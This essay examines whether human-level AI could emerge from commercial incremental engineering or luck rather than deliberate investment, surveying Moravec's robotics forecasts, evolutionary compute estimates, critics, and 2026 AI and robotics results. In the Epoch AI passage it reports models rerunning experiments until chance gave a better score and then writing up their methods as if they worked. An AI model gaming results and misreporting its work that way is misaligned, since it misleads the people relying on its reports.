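# Can human-level machine intelligence arise from incremental engineering without deliberate investment?

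## What the question asks

Human-level machine intelligence is software that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Several large companies now spend heavily to develop it, but the question of whether such spending is necessary is older than their efforts. Natural selection produced human intelligence in small steps, without planning or investment, and some writers have concluded that ordinary engineering, or even luck, could produce a human-level machine too. Others think that building one requires investment aimed at that goal, or that funding will always be available because each step towards it is profitable.

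### Human-level machine intelligence and incremental engineering

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) gave the definition above in a footnote to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They added that uniformly human-level performance is unlikely, since software already beats people in many fields. A machine therefore qualifies only when the weakest of its important abilities reaches human level, and by then its strongest will be far past any human's. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, describe human-level AI as systems that can learn almost any task humans can, including scientific, economic and military ones, and that therefore make "robust substitutes for human labor".

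Small changes in the definition of human-level machine intelligence can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two median forecasts from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines. The question here concerns only capability, so a machine that could do the work counts even if no business has adopted it.

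Incremental engineering means making many small improvements to working systems, each for its own immediate use. One example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (a program that learns to predict text) to a fixed standard in the shortest time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* treats the contest as a public record of cumulative effort on one problem. Even Muon, a training method that the essay ranks among the deeper entries, cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Contestants aim for a faster run and need no opinion about human-level machines to do so.

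### Three kinds of spending

"Investment" is the harder word, because three different kinds of spending have helped AI along.

Deliberate investment is money and labour spent on trying to build human-level machine intelligence. A company makes such an investment when it hires researchers to build a machine that can do any intellectual job. Spending on narrower AI products pays for software with a limited task, such as translating documents. Spending on unrelated technology pays for things that AI later turns out to need, as when people who bought graphics cards to play video games funded the development of chips that now train language models. A benefit to AI from work funded for another purpose is called a spillover.

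The meaning of "without deliberate investment" depends on which spending we remove. If only the deliberate investment disappears, a translation company still pays for a better language model next year because its customers want fewer mistakes. If spending on AI products disappears as well, nobody pays for the translation program, but gamers still buy graphics cards, and a student can try out a learning program on one at home. If the unrelated technology disappears too, the student has no fast chip to use, and the answer is plainly no and of little interest. Read strictly, the phrase excludes only deliberate investment, and that version has the most at stake. The second version, which also excludes spending on AI products, is the proper test for anyone who thinks luck would be enough.

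Actual spending is harder to sort into these kinds than the definitions suggest. In October 2026 Microsoft presented MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses illness. It looks like a narrower AI product, though Microsoft AI titled the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, points out that most of the system's accuracy comes from the general-purpose models underneath, and that Microsoft's method of coordinating them adds some more. If developers built those general models in pursuit of human-level intelligence, then the medical product depends on deliberate investment, and without that investment it might have been much worse. A hospital that pays for diagnoses also helps to pay for the general models, so the same money can serve both aims.

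### Four answers

One answer is that firms can eventually produce human-level machine intelligence by improving their products for customers, without ever aiming for it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected it to grow out of successive generations of commercial robots. A second answer is that luck is enough, since someone may find the decisive method by serendipity, recognising its value while looking for something else. Other writers hold that deliberate investment is needed, because some necessary steps earn nothing by themselves and only someone who wants the end result will pay for them. The last answer is that each advance earns or promises enough to attract funds for the next, so a world with steadily improving AI and no deliberate investment would not stay that way for long.

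The last of these is a doubt about the question itself. Someone who holds it can agree that building human-level machines takes a great deal of money directed at that goal and still think that nobody has to decide to provide it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a series of useful products, each a small advance on the last, connects today's software to a human-level machine. If it does, a firm can build such a machine while planning only for next year's sales. If the series is broken by a large advance that yields nothing to sell along the way, someone has to make that advance by accident or fund it deliberately.

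### Natural selection as a search

Evolution by natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. The members of a population differ slightly, partly because copying errors (mutations) alter their genes. Some of these differences affect how many offspring an animal leaves. Genes that lead to more offspring become more common in the next generation, new mutations arise, and the cycle repeats. This can be described as a search through possible organisms, in which mutation generates candidates that are kept or lost depending on how well they reproduce. The search has no foresight, so a mutation gets no advantage from being useful in combination with others that have not yet arisen, and if it does harm in the meantime it tends to die out.

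Evolution was also a very wasteful way to search for intelligence, for several reasons that Shulman and Bostrom list. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and a better brain often uses more energy and takes longer to mature, which can outweigh the benefit of smarter behaviour. In a deadly environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of the selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defences in the continuing contest with parasites. Lethal mutations keep recurring because evolution keeps no record of past failures. Populations also get stuck at designs that no small change improves, even when a larger change would produce a much better one. An engineer who set out to evolve intelligent software could avoid much of this waste.

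Shulman and Bostrom contrast two accounts of how evolution produced human intelligence. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so intelligence evolves on perhaps one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Human existence is compatible with both, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question.

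Incremental engineering resembles natural selection in that each step has to be useful right away, whether to a customer or to an organism. But engineers can also look ahead, copy a good part from one design into another, and tolerate a period in which the new version is worse than the old. Such a period costs money to get through, and that is much of what deliberate investment pays for.

### Training compute as a measure of effort

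Modern AI systems also come from a search. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers to reduce those errors. Each arithmetic operation in this process is a FLOP, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. A chip that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS for a day performs about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Since chips and electricity cost money, training compute roughly links what a developer spends to how much searching the money buys.

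Shulman and Bostrom used the same unit to put a size on evolution's effort. They started from 10<sup>19</sup> insects with about 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each, which makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. A very simple computer model of one neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS. To replay a billion years of nervous systems within a single year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life did. The product is

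10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> FLOPS.

Their estimates run from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, depending on how detailed the model of the neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the day reached 10<sup>16</sup>. They thought engineers might need far less than the estimates, because a search that avoided evolution's waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they saw no good way to tell which.

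That uncertainty shows the limit of compute as a measure, since it captures how much searching is done but not how cleverly. The contestant who brought Muon to the speedrun reached the same standard with about a fifth less training time. Methods that reach the same performance with less computation are called algorithmic progress, and some of them cost very little to find.

### AI in December 2026

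In some fields AI now works at or above the level of the best human experts. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate, and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

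Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, comes closer to everyday professional work. Its system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, asking for information and ordering tests, and diagnosed 83% of them correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the cases were simulations and that each physician worked alone, so the margin over a hospital's team of specialists is probably smaller.

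Progress has also been fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025, and 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

AI models still fall short on open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours each on graphics chips and asked them to invent a training technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Adjusted for its slower running, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better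 score, then wrote up their methods as though they worked. Newer models, which probably had the human method in their training data, still could not fully match it, so coming up with the idea is only part of the difficulty.

Epoch AI also tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that stronger models released soon afterwards also fell short of the standard for an employee.

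Whether all this amounts to human-level machine intelligence again depends on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses the standard of matching most human experts in most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer, and judges that the newest models are "almost" there. "Virtually all domains of interest" is a stricter standard. AI has not met it yet, since those domains surely include research and ordinary office work, but the gap is narrow enough that even a year-old assessment would be unreliable.

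### A counterfactual question

We can no longer treat the question as a forecast and wait to see what ordinary engineering produces, as we could when Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012. Developers have openly pursued general intelligence for years, with budgets that now rank among the largest in industry, and Owen and Bye note that the leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers. If a human-level machine appears in the next few years, it will be the result of deliberate investment, but its arrival will not show that the investment was necessary.

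The remaining question is whether the same result would have come without the deliberate investment, and if so, how much later. Answering it requires working out what would have taken the place of that investment. Many of the engineers would have worked on narrower AI products, which might have led to some of the same discoveries.

The delay could range from short to endless. Suppose, for illustration, that deliberate investment lets a developer buy 1,000 times as much computing as a product budget would cover. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, the product budget would buy the same computing about 20 years later. Algorithmic progress would shorten the wait. If AI investment had funded part of the improvement in chips, the wait would be longer. And if reaching one necessary idea required a stretch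 of work that produced nothing sellable, cheaper computers alone would never make up for the missing investment.

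## The case that ordinary commercial engineering is enough

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for nearly thirty years that machines would become intelligent much as animals did. Every ancestor of a living animal survived and bred with the brain it had, so an unbroken line of workable creatures leads from the first nervous systems to humans. Moravec expected a similar line of robots, each useful enough to sell and slightly more capable than the last. Nobody along the line would have to aim for a human-level machine or know how to build one. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that this path "demands no great theories or insights", though they would help.

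### Small stages and fast computers

Moravec first set out the argument at Stanford University in May 1976, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). He took encouragement from octopuses and crows, whose cleverness evolved separately from ours, and then explained why it helps to build in stages. To find the best arrangement of many parts, a designer may have to test a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the designer perfects small subassemblies first and then joins them, the number grows exponentially only within each stage, and the totals for the stages are added instead of multiplied.

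If a machine had 30 parts with two options each, testing every combination would take 2<sup>30</sup> trials, about a billion. Testing the parts in six stages of five would take 6 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 192 trials, plus some work on fitting the stages together. A machine built this way will probably be less efficient than the best possible one, and Moravec thought the same was true of animals.

Building a machine from subassemblies helps only if someone can tell a good subassembly from a bad one before the whole machine exists. Natural selection does this for animals, which live or die with what they have. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) expected customers to do it for robots. Robots that sold would stay in production and improve, and "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice".

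The rest of the 1976 essay was about computer speed. Moravec, who worked on computer vision, estimated that his laboratory's PDP-10 was about a million times too slow to match human sight. He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years. He compared the problem to building early aircraft, writing that "with enough power anything will fly." An inventor with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but a strong engine can get a poor wing off the ground, and the inventor can improve it later.

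### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec's later forecasts all depend on an estimate of the computing that a human brain does. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists know its circuits well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows. The retina covers about a million small regions of the image, and it checks each one for an edge or a movement ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second. A good program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes

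10<sup>6</sup> × 10 × 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). By 2000 he had raised the cost of a detection to a few hundred instructions, and he wrote "over 1,000 MIPS" instead.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up his estimate for the retina by weight. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, which weighs about 0.02 grams. This gave him a rounded figure of 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, for the brain. He admitted that the extrapolation was risky.

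Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain in two ways. First, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). If each stores one byte, the brain has 100 million megabytes of memory, or one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio that computers had kept throughout their history. Second, he compared the brain with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no measurement of Kasparov to support that fraction, so the comparison adds little.

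In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg doubted the scaling step because the retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, and so a poor sample of the brain. Sandberg counted the signals that pass between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that his number could be wrong in either direction. Computers were then doubling in power every year, so a hundredfold error would delay his forecast by only about seven years.

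### Ten million times faster than evolution

Moravec also compared the histories of nervous systems and computers by setting the largest nervous systems of each geological period beside the memories of large computers, counting one neuron as one bit.

| Animals | Neurons | Millions of years ago | Computer memory in bits | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | a few hundred | 570 | a few hundred | 1940 |
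| First vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 | 100,000 | 1955 |
| Amphibians | a few million | 370 | millions | 1965 |
| Small mammals | several hundred million | 220 | 100 million | 1985 |
| Early primates | several billion | under 65 | several billion | 1995 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 | tens of billions | 2000 |
| Humans | 100 billion | 0 | 100 billion | 2005 (forecast) |

From the top row to the bottom, the animals took 570 million years and the computers took 65 years, a ratio of about 9 million. The ratio for single rows varies between roughly 6 and 15 million, which is consistent for figures this rough. Moravec, using round numbers, observed that computers grew as much in a decade as nervous systems did in a hundred million years, and concluded that technology was repeating the evolution of mind at ten million times the original speed.

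The comparison establishes a rate of growth in size. Moravec acknowledged that pairing one neuron with one bit was arbitrary, and a computer with as many bits as a frog has neurons does not behave like a frog. To turn the rate into a forecast, he also had to assume that the time evolution took is a rough measure of how hard the engineering will be, as he stated in *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003). Animals went from the first nervous systems to guppy-sized brains in about 200 million years, and robots made similar progress in about 20 years. The remaining 350 million years of evolution to humans should then take engineers about 35 years, which would put human-level robots near 2038.

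### From vacuum cleaners to human-like robots

The first product on Moravec's commercial route was a "navigation head", a basketball-sized unit with cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer that could be mounted on existing factory vehicles. A worker could teach the vehicle a new route by leading it along once. Moravec counted 10,000 driverless carts, 100,000 cleaning machines and perhaps a million forklift trucks as candidates for the unit. The income and experience would then support a $1,000 robot vacuum cleaner for homes, with 100 million possible customers. Later models would gain arms for dusting and picking things up, until one machine could run programs for almost any simple chore. He called this machine the universal robot and expected four generations of it.

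The first generation of robots would follow their programs rigidly. The second would learn from reward and punishment. For example, a robot that kept banging its elbow on a kitchen cabinet would gradually switch to the other arm. The third would rehearse a task in a simulation of the room before attempting it. The fourth would add abstract reasoning, borrowed from conventional AI programs. Moravec gave dates for these machines in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) and revised them several times.

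| Generation | MIPS (2000 estimate) | Date given in 1991 | Date given in 1999–2000 | Date given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lizard-like | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | 2010 | 2020 |
| 2. Mouse-like | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | – | about 2033 |
| 3. Monkey-like | 5 million | 2020–2030 | – | about 2043 |
| 4. Human-like | 100 million | 2030–2040 | 2040 | about 2053 |

In the 12 years from 1991 to 2003, Moravec's predicted dates for the last three generations of robots slipped by at least 13 years, so he expected a longer wait in 2003 than he had in 1991. His dates were also inconsistent within a single year, since the slides for *Robots* (Moravec, 2000) already place universal robots around 2020.

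Moravec was firmer about the outcome, and called intelligent machines a "near-term inevitability" unless some cataclysm intervened. He argued that each technical step has a rough counterpart in evolution, so a working design should exist at every stage, and that each step is likely to benefit the people who invent, make and use it, so someone will want to pay for it. More sales would bring competitors and better engineering, which would bring more sales. He thought robots suited this process better than desktop computers did, because a computer's user can do the hard parts, such as looking at the world and typing in what is there, whereas a robot's maker has to automate them before the product works at all.

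The second reason does not follow from the first. A monkey only has to survive and reproduce, while a monkey-like robot has to be worth more to a buyer than a human worker or a simpler machine. The fossil record can't show whether it would be. Moravec knew that earlier commercial robots had mostly been unprofitable, but he blamed weak computers, which he expected to improve soon.

### Narrow AI that widens by degrees

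In *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, Tomasik expects narrow AI to become general AI through many small gains in ability, with no single moment of change. This case for gradual progress does not need robots or a fixed series of animals to imitate. He cites a program DeepMind built in 2015 that learned to play many Atari video games, where earlier programs could each play only one. He also cites OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which could translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way without specific training for any of those tasks.

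Tomasik's reason for expecting more of the same is that intelligence probably has many interacting parts, as an economy does. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important industries. One grows by 10,000% in a year, to 101 times its size, and the others grow by 2%. The whole economy then becomes

0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 2

times as large. Even an enormous breakthrough in one part only doubles the total. Aeroplanes and nuclear weapons arrived more suddenly, he suggests, because they depended on a few simple principles of physics. He grants that neither side of this debate has a knock-down argument.

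Small improvements can add up to a large total, but human-level machine intelligence, as defined here, depends on the weakest important ability. Progress could therefore look smooth for decades while one necessary ability is still missing. Small improvements also may not be profitable, and Tomasik describes how ability might grow without saying who would fund it. Both of his examples came from companies pursuing general intelligence, so they are better evidence that progress can be gradual than that it can happen without that aim.

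### Whether faster computers are enough

John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, answered the 1976 essay within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day could produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster, a thousand times the speedup Moravec had asked for. He suspected that existing computers would be enough with the right program, but conceded that the shortest route might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

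He also argued from Moravec's own figures that computers lacked more than speed. By those figures, human sight applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of a million points, so all 1,000 would take just under two days. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. If speed were the only thing missing, a patient researcher could already show a computer seeing properly, though slowly. Moravec had by then used several times that much computer time.

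This argument shows that the vision researchers of 1976 lacked ideas as well as speed. It is weaker against Moravec's claim in the same essay that fast machines help people find ideas by letting them compare rival schemes by experiment. A researcher who must wait two days for each image can run few experiments. Later events supported Moravec's claim. Once computers reached about 100 MIPS in the 1990s, programs that adjusted their own settings from examples, which no one could have tried properly on a PDP-10, did better than programs tuned by hand.

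McCarthy's other objection was about evolution. Moravec had recommended neural networks partly because animals have them. McCarthy called this a fallacy, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Engineers may have better options that no series of viable animals could reach. Moravec's revised essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), adds that if something evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard. Both claims can be true, because McCarthy's removes a reason for copying the brain but does not challenge the inference that engineers can match it somehow. Engineers need not follow the animals' route, though, and Moravec's timetable assumed that they would.

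### Whether the shortage was of knowledge

In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), Moravec used the history of AI to argue that computer speed matters. He wrote that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because research budgets fell as fast as computers became cheaper. Researchers began on $10 million machines and ended on personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. After 1990 the computing power available to them rose, and within a few years computers could read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

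The economist Robin Hanson found a selection effect in this evidence. Moravec's examples were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, and Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need too much processing. They had instead chosen problems where progress seemed to depend on how much a program knew, such as common-sense reasoning. If they were right about their own fields, faster computers would not help there, and successes in Moravec's fields could not prove them wrong.

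Moravec replied that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought. Most human skill is unconscious, he said, and takes enormous processing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson noticed that this granted half of his point, and asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering the knowledge. Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vast computing power, but thought that speed was the limit for now. He expected a growing robot industry to supply the knowledge. He argued that the trial and error required must be feasible, because evolution took no more than about 10<sup>18</sup> "survival experiments", including failures.

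That number is less reassuring than he suggested, because a million engineers who each ran a thousand trials a year would need a billion years to reach 10<sup>18</sup>. The argument works only if human foresight makes each trial worth a great many of nature's, or if computers run most of the trials. Hanson asked how many trials the task needs and what each one costs, and Moravec's simple model of researchers and computer budgets included neither.

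Both men were partly right. Language models needed a vast amount of knowledge, as Hanson's researchers had said. They acquired it by training on text, which made gathering knowledge a problem that fast processors could handle. But people had written that text for their own reasons, and Moravec's working robots had no part in collecting it.

### The forecast in 2026

Moravec's hardware estimate has held up best. He predicted in 1998 that 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in 2022 at $1,599 and performs about 80 trillion operations a second. These arithmetic operations are not quite the kind of instruction he counted, but the forecast was very good for one made 24 years earlier. He did worse on memory. The card holds 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of the 100 million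 megabytes he thought a brain needs.

His economic reasoning about that hardware was further off. Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to pass the brain's power by about 2008, but thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people are so much cheaper. He concluded that AI would have to wait for the $1,000 computer. Yet in the same paper he explains that a robot, unlike an animal, needs to be trained only once, after which its maker can copy the result into any number of machines. Companies now justify far more expensive computers by spreading the cost of one huge training run over millions of users.

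The universal robot did not arrive in 2010 or 2020. Robot vacuum cleaners came early, and by 2003 Moravec could report that customers seemed to like the $200 Roomba, but it did not lead to general household robots. 1X sells a humanoid, the NEO, for $20,000, and a person in a virtual-reality headset operates it (Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). Vargas likewise judged that the NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores (*Home robots can already walk*, 2026).

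Figure, another humanoid maker, tested its robots in 30 homes they had not encountered before. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, completing the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). This is progress, since a version without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%, but it is far below the standard Moravec had learned from industrial customers, who wanted six months between mistakes.

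Moravec's own company followed the plan most closely but did not get past its early stages. He co-founded Seegrid in 2003 to sell self-navigating carts and expected the first within about a year. Seegrid dates its autonomous tow tractor to 2009 and its hundredth sale to 2015. Its vehicles had driven more than 15 million miles by 2023, so the technology works and customers pay for it. But the products are still trucks for factories and warehouses, and the income did not lead to household machines.

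Moravec's most informative error was about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He expected them to master seeing and moving first, as animals did, and abstract reasoning last. He compared perception to puddles that engineers could slowly deepen into pools, and asked of reasoning programs, "can pools be filled surface down?" He doubted it, and predicted that such programs would continue to lack broad verbal common sense. By 2026, AI models could converse on almost any subject and had helped to prove new mathematical theorems, while no robot could be trusted to clean an unfamiliar house.

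General language models have since begun to take over robot control. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an employee connected GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to a cheap robot arm and some brushes. After five attempts, the model painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. By late November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

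Two tests show how far language models have come in controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, then was tested in new rooms and lighting with only the notes and code it had kept. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It also controlled real two-armed robots for the company XDOF and completed 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous tries, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

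Moravec favoured perception programs that learned from examples, and he was right about the method, though wrong about where it would first succeed. Language models also learn from examples. The reasoning programs he dismissed were sets of hand-written rules, and they did fail to acquire common sense. He wrote in 1991 that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, and that it feels harder to us only because our brains are so well adapted to the physical world. That should have led him to expect machines to master mathematics before housework.

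Moravec also described what would count against his view. If computers matched the whole brain's power and robots still lacked particular skills, he wrote, then brains must have some ability that computers lack. Cheap hardware has been near his estimate of that power for about four years, and robots' dexterity still lags. But with scores doubling in two months, it looks more like robots are slow to acquire this skill than unable to.

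The reversal removes one of his two reasons for calling the outcome inevitable. If AI did not follow the path of animal evolution, the viability of every animal on that path does not assure us that every machine on AI's actual path could be sold. There may still have been a chain of profitable products, with translation and writing software instead of robots, but the evidence for it has to come from the software business.

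### Public money in Moravec's laboratory

Moravec's theory relied on customers much more than his own research did. According to the acknowledgements of *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had supported the work since 1999, and earlier support came from the Office of Naval Research, NASA and a Pennsylvania state programme, along with a few companies and his university. The Navy was already supporting the laboratory by 1985, as its contract number appears on that year's annual report, *Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Moravec, 1986).

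Public money also paid for the step most important to Moravec's commercial plan. His group began working on statistical maps for robots in the 1980s, and in 1992 it found a way to make three-dimensional maps practical. DARPA then funded the project that turned them into a prototype for commercial products. A web page Moravec wrote in 2003, Seegrid's first year, lists the DARPA reports behind the company's technology. No customer bought a robot that used these maps until about twenty years after the research began.

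None of these grants was a deliberate investment in human-level machine intelligence. The DARPA programme was for mobile robot software, and a navy or a space agency has uses for a vehicle that can steer itself. Moravec's career therefore fits the claim that progress can come without anyone paying for the final goal, but it is a much poorer fit for the narrower claim that sales alone will fund each step.

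## The case that serendipity is enough

Moravec's route to human-level machines needs a buyer at every step, but luck could in principle get AI past a stage where there is nothing to sell. People who give luck a large role have made three separate claims. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, suggested that a mind could appear unplanned in a large enough computer network. Others have thought that a program built to make money might turn out to be generally intelligent by accident. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman make the boldest claim, that great discoveries come only from searches that do not aim at them.

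### Networks that wake up

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. One was that large computer networks and their users might "wake up". He expected the event to surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined one of them protesting that the team was "just tweaking some parameters". He gave no mechanism and based his confidence on the steady improvement of hardware. He said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030.

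Recent writers have proposed a mechanism. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a financial report that no single AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) can write. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the jobs and writes up the results. Firms have a reason to build such agents separately, because a cheap specialist is often good enough. If enough specialists could find and hire one another, the network might be able to do anything a person can, even though no single agent could. People might not recognise at first that this had happened. In *The gathering swarm*, Gharbawi argues similarly from the examples of ant colonies and brains, but grants that today's distributed systems lack the agency that general intelligence needs.

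Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes close to the conditions Vinge described. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 very hard exam questions on the network, which had more than two million agents. No agent commented on 98.4% of the posts, and discussion reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions. Working alone, two models that often power these agents answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly. Even on the 35 questions that drew comments, discussion got 8.6% right, compared with 14.3% and 20.0% for the single models.

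In an easier test, the researchers spread the facts needed for a school arithmetic problem over several comments, so that an agent had to combine them. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from the network's regular agents. But when agents tried to answer, they were right 11 times out of 12, so they could combine information from others but mostly did not. This fits research on human groups. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) recounts findings that a group's performance depends on how its members take turns and read one another, and hardly at all on their average IQ.

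Moltbook is an imperfect test. Its activity peaks during North American and European business hours, according to *The Moltbook Files* (2026), so humans probably prompt many of the posts. The models were also weaker than those of December 2026. Still, the result counts against the idea that size alone is enough. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect the next great advance to come from societies of people and agents. But they think developers should put as much effort into the institutions of those societies as into the agents, which would take planning and money.

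If a network did reach human-level intelligence by accident, only the way its parts were combined would be accidental. As with Microsoft's diagnosis system, much of its ability would come from the general models it was built on, and those are products of deliberate investment.

### General intelligence by mistake

*AI origin question* (hairyfigment, 2015), on the discussion site LessWrong, listed some ordinary programs that might turn into a general intelligence, including an improved version of Apple's assistant Siri and programs that write advertisements people click on, trade stocks, make viral music videos or write code. Another user, Viliam, thought the incentive to make a program general was strongest for stock trading, because an advertisement about nanotechnology only has to be interesting, while a trading program must judge whether a nanotechnology company's plans are realistic,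 and do the same for every other industry. Viliam added that this incentive does not mean the problem has been solved.

A third user, Manfred, made the main objection, which is that people who know enough about AI to make one of these programs generally intelligent by mistake also know enough to do it on purpose. Manfred argued that somebody will want to, and that a person who is trying will probably succeed before a person who isn't. hairyfigment replied by asking how people would have gotten that knowledge, and whether nobody would have used it to make a lot of money before it was "knowably sufficient".

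The word "knowably" is important here. Suppose a firm's advertising program will become general once it has ten times as much computing power, and nobody can predict this. The firm already has everything it needs to build a general mind deliberately, but it may build one by accident while trying to sell more products. Manfred's argument is strongest when builders can predict what their methods will produce, but developers of language models have often been surprised by what theirs produced.

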